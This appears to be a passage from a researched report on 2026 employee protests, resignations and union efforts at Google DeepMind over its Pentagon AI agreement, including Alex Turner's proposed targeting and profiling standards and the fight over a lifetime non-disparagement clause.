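Hassabis has chosen to stay and use his influence. He told his biographer that he gave up trying to bind Google with formal safeguards and decided to build trust instead, so that he would be "at the table" when a safety issue came up. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner asks what this has achieved. He argues that the agreement was about as clear a test as Google's Gemini project will ever face, and the critics inside the company got no binding provisions.

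Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse. Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest after an ethics review is also some evidence that objections inside the company can still work. But on the agreement itself, Turner's argument is hard to answer. After a few years, people who stay to have influence should be able to point to something they have influenced.

Hirschman also thought that voice works better when the speaker can credibly threaten to leave. Turner used similar reasoning in planning his campaign. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen to a handful of people it could hardly replace. So he concentrated on Jeff Dean, who helped lead Gemini, and hoped Dean would threaten to resign before Google signed. Mayrhofer and Turner themselves resigned after the signing, when their departures could no longer work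 as a threat.

The choice between exit and voice was less painful for Mayrhofer because, as a part-time adviser in another country, he had hardly any voice to lose. His farewell letter reached far more people than an internal complaint from Linz would have. Hirschman pointed out that some people have reason to keep arguing after they leave, because what the organisation does still affects them. Mayrhofer is one of them, because he fears that the Pentagon will use Google's AI against Europeans.

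### What do his colleagues owe?

Mayrhofer told Business Insider that he did not blame colleagues for staying, since many of them depend on their salaries. He was right, though money is only part of the reason. Most people in Android security contribute as little to the agreement as he did, so they would have no strong duty to resign even if they did not need the money.

Income matters more for people whose work does reach the Pentagon. Needing the job doesn't make their contribution smaller, but it can be a good excuse for staying, as it is for a junior Gemini engineer whose visa depends on the job. A senior researcher whom every AI company would like to hire usually lacks that excuse, and may also have more influence to use before leaving. But even a sought-after researcher can lose his income if he doesn't want to move to a competitor. Turner told readers that he was unemployed after he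 left and had turned down an approach from OpenAI.

The duty is strongest for those who also made a promise. Turner thinks that people who signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons have three honest options: explain how staying is compatible with it, say openly that they no longer hold to it, or quit. That seems fair, and the first two are much smaller sacrifices than giving up a career. Dean, who signed the pledge, has since left Google, though a comment by Turner leaves open whether the agreement was the reason.

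Short of resigning, employees can also refuse to work on systems for the Pentagon, ask for a transfer, or sign a letter. According to Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Sofia Liguori had joined Google DeepMind to work on electricity grids, and used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the agreement. She resigned in October.

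## Who else protested, and did it change anything?

Hundreds of Google employees protested against the agreement. At least three besides Mayrhofer resigned at least partly because of it: Alex Turner, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, all of Google DeepMind. As far as outsiders know, the terms have not changed since Google signed them in April 2026. The protests did have smaller effects. Some Pentagon officials hesitated about Google before the signing, and after Liguori resigned, Google told its British staff that it would not hold people who leave to a lifetime ban on criticism. Nobody has shown that Mayrhofer's own resignation changed anything.

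### A petition in February and a letter in April

In late February, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, about 250 employees signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do "everything in your power" to stop any deal that crossed Anthropic's two red lines, on autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The petition was private, but the New York Times obtained it. According to a footnote described in the Times report, which Turner quotes, many signatories opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world but left this out of the request to improve their chances.

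Turner, who wrote the petition, now regrets that decision. Even if Google had agreed to everything in it, Europeans such as Mayrhofer would have had no more protection from surveillance than before.

In their letter of April 2026, employees went further and asked Pichai to refuse all classified AI work. Reported numbers of signatories range from 580 to about 1,000, probably because people kept signing. Nolan gives "close to 600" when news of the likely deal leaked, and reports from the day Google signed it give more than 600. A week later, an anonymous DeepMind researcher told her the total was around a thousand. "More than 600" is therefore the safest figure for those who objected before Google signed.

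### Alex Turner's campaign

Turner first objected to a different customer, the Department of Homeland Security. In January its officers killed at least two people, and he learned that Google sold cloud services to the agencies involved. He wrote to Dean, who had publicly criticized the immigration agency ICE. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud. Turner did, and none of them replied. He then asked Dean to lunch, and Dean agreed to meet some weeks later.

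By the time they met, Turner was mainly trying to stop a Pentagon deal. He wanted Dean to threaten to resign, and several senior employees had signalled that they would back Dean if he did. But Turner designed the plan to need only Dean. He reasoned that if it depended on a group, Google could offer a few members large bonuses. Once some accepted, the others would no longer trust each other to leave, and the threat would fail.

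He also looked for help outside Google. At a conference in Paris, he asked Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher and long-standing campaigner against autonomous weapons, to speak up for Anthropic. Russell told the audience that the association running the conference would probably poll its members on a statement of support if there was time, but it never did.

Turner had more success in March, when Anthropic sued the Pentagon. AI professionals from competing companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and Dean signed it after Turner approached him. Turner says he recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from DeepMind. He also urged Google's lawyers to file a brief in the company's name, as Microsoft did, but Google stayed out of the case.

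Turner brought a 25-page proposal to the lunch, held in Mountain View on 17 March, and suggested that Dean lead the oversight body it described. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. One of them passed him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but told him an answer would take months. Turner replied that they might not have months, because Hegseth's memorandum gave suppliers until 8 July to accept "any lawful use". He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and heard nothing more before Google signed.

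After the signing, Turner found he could not do any more work for Google. When he published his account on 15 July, he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the agreement, Mayrhofer.

### What the proposal would have done

One of Turner's two standards concerned human control of targeting, and the other concerned profiling. The targeting standard applied even if Google supplied only one component of a larger system, so Google could not have met it by pointing out that Gemini is a general-purpose model and that the Pentagon had built the rest. Turner exempted systems that shoot down incoming munitions, where a human may be too slow.

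Under the profiling standard, the government could not use Google's AI to turn bulk data into files on people it was not already investigating. It could not start analysing someone solely because of their political opinions, or use the AI's output as its only reason to look at them more closely. The fictional Dutch hydrologist, whose emails and hotel stay Gemini turned into a suspicious profile, would have had a good claim to protection under this rule.

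If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would have asked for the legal memoranda behind the intended uses and then decided which uses to support. Google would have seen the government lawyers' reasoning instead of relying on their conclusion. The Pentagon would probably have resisted this part most, because Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto.

Inside Google, a review body of seven senior employees would have examined defence contracts. The chief scientist would have appointed them. Turner tried to make the body easy for management to accept:

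- The cloud division, which sells the contracts, would hold two of the seven seats.
- Members would take no part in reviewing their own deals.
- A review could delay a contract by ten days at most.
- The body could only advise, so Pichai could overrule it.

A yearly report to all of Google's AI staff would have disclosed any decision to overrule the body. To abolish the body, Google would have had to give notice and reveal which of the body's findings were still unresolved. Turner wanted to prevent Google from dropping its commitments as quietly as he thought it had dropped the 2018 list.

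The contract limits seem more valuable than the review body, whose main power was to embarrass management in front of its own staff. In April Pichai signed on the day hundreds of employees publicly asked him not to, so a critical paragraph in an internal report might not have stopped him either. The body also depended on the chief scientist, whom Turner deliberately trusted to appoint its members. Management could one day have chosen a successor who appointed more compliant members, whereas a binding contract clause would have applied no matter who held the post.

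### Which parts depend on Turner's word

Evidence outside Turner's account supports much of this story. The New York Times reported on the petition, Dean's signature on the court brief is public, and Turner has published a generic version of his proposal. Another DeepMind researcher separately described the managers' assurances that Google would not give in.

Turner is the only source for his private dealings with Dean, Hassabis and the policy staff, the promises of support from senior colleagues, and the praise he reports from an unnamed expert on military law. He admits that readers cannot check how he characterizes private conversations and tells them to weigh his account accordingly. He also refuses to describe most of what Dean said at lunch, which protects Dean's privacy but leaves readers without Dean's side.

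Turner's most serious criticism is that Dean could have stopped the agreement but probably never threatened to leave. He reasons that such a threat would have won at least some binding limits. But Pichai might have accepted Dean's departure rather than risk the treatment Anthropic received. Dean may also have argued against the agreement in private and lost, so its weak terms don't show that nobody with influence tried to get binding limits.

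### Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori

Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, criticized the agreement publicly while he still worked there. In his essay *Trust is not Governance*, he concluded, like Turner, that employees and the public should not have to rely on the good intentions of a few leaders. He resigned in October. According to 王, Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in classified military settings, or to develop superintelligent AI safely later on.

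Liguori's objections began with Google's work for Israel. Since 2021, Google and Amazon have had a $1.2 billion contract, called Project Nimbus, to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that she learned about the contract's role in the war in Gaza while on maternity leave. Google says this work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks. When Liguori returned in August 2025, she wrote to her team asking to discuss the contract at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She says Google deleted links she posted to news articles if they contained the word "genocide". She came to describe her own project, on saving energy in electricity grids, as "building the nice face of the devil".

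The Pentagon agreement was the last straw for her, though she did not formally resign until 20 October. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she also rejected the race to build general-purpose AI and predicted that deploying AI agents in today's society would be "a net evil". Her reasons were broader than Mayrhofer's, so a better Pentagon contract would probably not have kept her at Google.

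The BBC also spoke to several other people who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). It gave no total. DeepMind has at least a thousand people in London, so several departures are noticeable but far from an exodus. Other researchers may have left for the same reason without telling a journalist.

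### The lifetime ban on criticism

Liguori took a legal risk by speaking to the press, because a non-disparagement clause in her contract barred her from criticizing the company for the rest of her life. She published the agreement, and more of her former colleagues began to object to the clause. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reported growing frustration among London staff on 5 November.

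That week a Google executive told employees in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving. Google had also changed the contracts of new employees, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), but researchers wanted it to amend existing contracts too. Deleting the clause would protect employees better than a promise not to enforce it, since a later manager could change the policy. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reports that by 1 December Google was considering amending existing contracts.

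This is the clearest concession any of the protesters won in 2026. It doesn't affect what the Pentagon may do with Gemini, but it could make future protests easier, because people who leave can explain why without fearing a lawsuit.

### The union at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's staff in Britain have sought a formal right to negotiate over their objections. They began organizing before the agreement, in February 2025, when Google deleted its list of excluded AI applications. On 5 May 2026 they asked Google to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The CWU said the workers wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026).

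Organizers reported that 98 percent had voted in favour. The vote took place within the CWU (Particle.news, *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals*), whose members can be expected to want a union, so the figure is weak evidence of support among the roughly 1,000 employees the unions want to represent. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionize.

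On 20 May the company declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)). The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that can order a ballot if it finds enough support. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarizes the dispute from a WIRED report. A CWU official complained that management had treated the talks as a "box-ticking exercise", while Google DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to both supporters and opponents of a union.

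Steinhorn writes that staff will vote soon and that the union would represent 1,200 people. The organizers hope more than half of them will take part. They want the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as helping a military automate killing.

Even a clear victory might not give them that right. Google DeepMind argues that a recognized union could negotiate only about matters such as hours and holiday, not about which contracts the company signs. The unions' request seems to support this, since the company described it in May as a request to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday". Employees could still use the union to organize a protest or a strike, and management would find it harder to ignore an elected body than a group chat. But they would probably need Google's agreement to bargain over military contracts.

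In November, Google gave a different union, Prospect, permission to recruit in its British offices. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) explains that Google did this after a new law granted unions access to workplaces. The permission therefore may not have been another concession.

### Why did protest work better in 2018?

In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed the letter against Project Maven, a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. In 2026 far fewer signed, and Google went ahead with the Pentagon agreement. Current and former employees told Nolan that staff have lost much of their leverage.

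One reason is that their jobs are less secure. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, says layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened tech workers, and that companies want to spend the savings on AI that they think may replace engineers. She adds that tech workers never built strong unions because employers used to treat them so well. This explains the caution of ordinary software engineers better than that of DeepMind researchers. The employees Steinhorn interviewed say DeepMind has not laid anyone off for years and worries a great deal about people leaving.

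Organizing is also harder than it was, because Google has closed many of its internal mailing lists. A petition is unlikely to reach 4,000 signatures if many potential supporters don't know it exists.

Competitors had also accepted similar terms before Google did, so its managers could present the agreement as normal. But competitors were willing to do the Pentagon's work in 2018 too, and Palantir took over Maven. The bigger change is in what happens to a company that refuses. Google lost a growing contract in 2018, but the government did not try to punish it. When Anthropic refused in 2026, it lost its government business and the Pentagon labelled it a security risk. Of Nolan's explanations, the risk of punishment seems the most important, because it would have weighed on Google's managers even if every employee had felt safe and well informed.

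The 2018 protesters also had an easier request, because Google only had to let an existing contract expire. In April 2026, employees wanted Google to turn down new business with the Pentagon. After Google signed, it would have had to break or renegotiate the contract to satisfy them.

### A resignation at OpenAI

Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, resigned in March 2026 over the company's Pentagon deal. She accepted that AI has an important role in national security but objected that OpenAI had announced the deal before properly defining its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, as NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that the deal made its red lines clear. Kalinowski's position was closer to Turner's than to Mayrhofer's, since she objected to how OpenAI handled the deal and not to having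 the Pentagon as a customer.

Altman apologized and promised to renegotiate parts of OpenAI's deal. But Kalinowski was only one source of pressure, since other employees also protested and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Google faced much less public anger two months later, perhaps because its deal was not the first of its kind. Many people also use Gemini through other Google products, which are harder to give up than a single chatbot. The comparison suggests that resignations have more influence when customers are also angry, though one case cannot prove it.

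### Did the protests worry the Pentagon?

Some evidence suggests that dissent at Google had an effect in Washington. The New York Times reported on 18 March, in an article Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had given up a military contract after the 2018 protests. Google employees then added to those concerns by signing the court brief for Anthropic. A former official said some people in the administration feared that Google might agree to broad use of its AI and later back out.

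The 2018 protest therefore still mattered eight years later. Turner believes he made the Pentagon more hesitant by recruiting Dean and nearly half of the Google signatories. That is plausible, but the newspaper's sources also mentioned the older protest and did not say how much weight the officials gave to each.

Despite the officials' doubts, Google and the Pentagon signed the agreement less than six weeks after the article appeared. Those doubts may even have made the terms worse from the protesters' point of view. A customer who fears that a supplier will change its mind has good reason to insist on a clause denying the supplier any veto, and on a promise to adjust the safety filters. No one involved has confirmed this, and the Pentagon was demanding broad access from every supplier anyway.

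Doubts about Google could also encourage the Pentagon to spread its work among more companies. That would reduce the harm if Google withdrew, but it would weaken the threat to withdraw.

### What Google has done since the signing

Google has continued to expand its defence business. In late July Amina Al Sherif announced that she had become its field chief technology officer for AI and defence. Her job is to connect DeepMind's research with military and national security customers, according to *Google Names Amina Al Sherif Field CTO for AI & Defense* (Jamison, 2026). She was promoted after almost four years at Google. Earlier, she was an intelligence analyst and "targeter" for a US special operations task force, and then the chief data ethics officer of an AI company.

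Her appointment matters to the protesters because many of them work at DeepMind and had hoped to keep their research away from the military. Her job is to connect that research with the military. She described the aim as responsible use, and her background in data ethics may help with that, but nothing in the announcement suggests that Google is pulling back from military work.

Konkel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services’ Dave Levy departs for Google* that Levy, a senior executive at Amazon Web Services since 2017, left for Google in August. His move is weaker evidence of a push into defence, since a cloud executive may serve many kinds of customers.

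Neither Google nor the Pentagon has announced any change to the agreement. Google has not publicly adopted Turner's standards or anything like his review body, and it has not publicly answered Mayrhofer's specific charges.

### Why the effect of one resignation is hard to measure

Mayrhofer announced his resignation three weeks after Google signed the agreement, so it cannot have influenced the original terms. Any later effect would be hard to separate from those of the letter, the union campaign and the other resignations, all of which concerned Google's military work.

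The effect of Liguori's protest is easier to judge than that of Mayrhofer's resignation. She publicly broke a particular clause, and within about two weeks Google said it would not enforce it. Her colleagues in London were pressing for the same thing, so her protest may not have been the only cause. Mayrhofer explained why he was leaving and wished his colleagues well, but he did not ask for a particular change that could be compared with what Google did next.

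Mayrhofer's letter might also have effects that never appear in the news. A security researcher in Vienna might read it and decide not to apply to Google. A manager might remember it a year from now and argue against a worse contract, or turn down a request to loosen a filter on a classified network. Even the people making these decisions might not know how much the letter had contributed.
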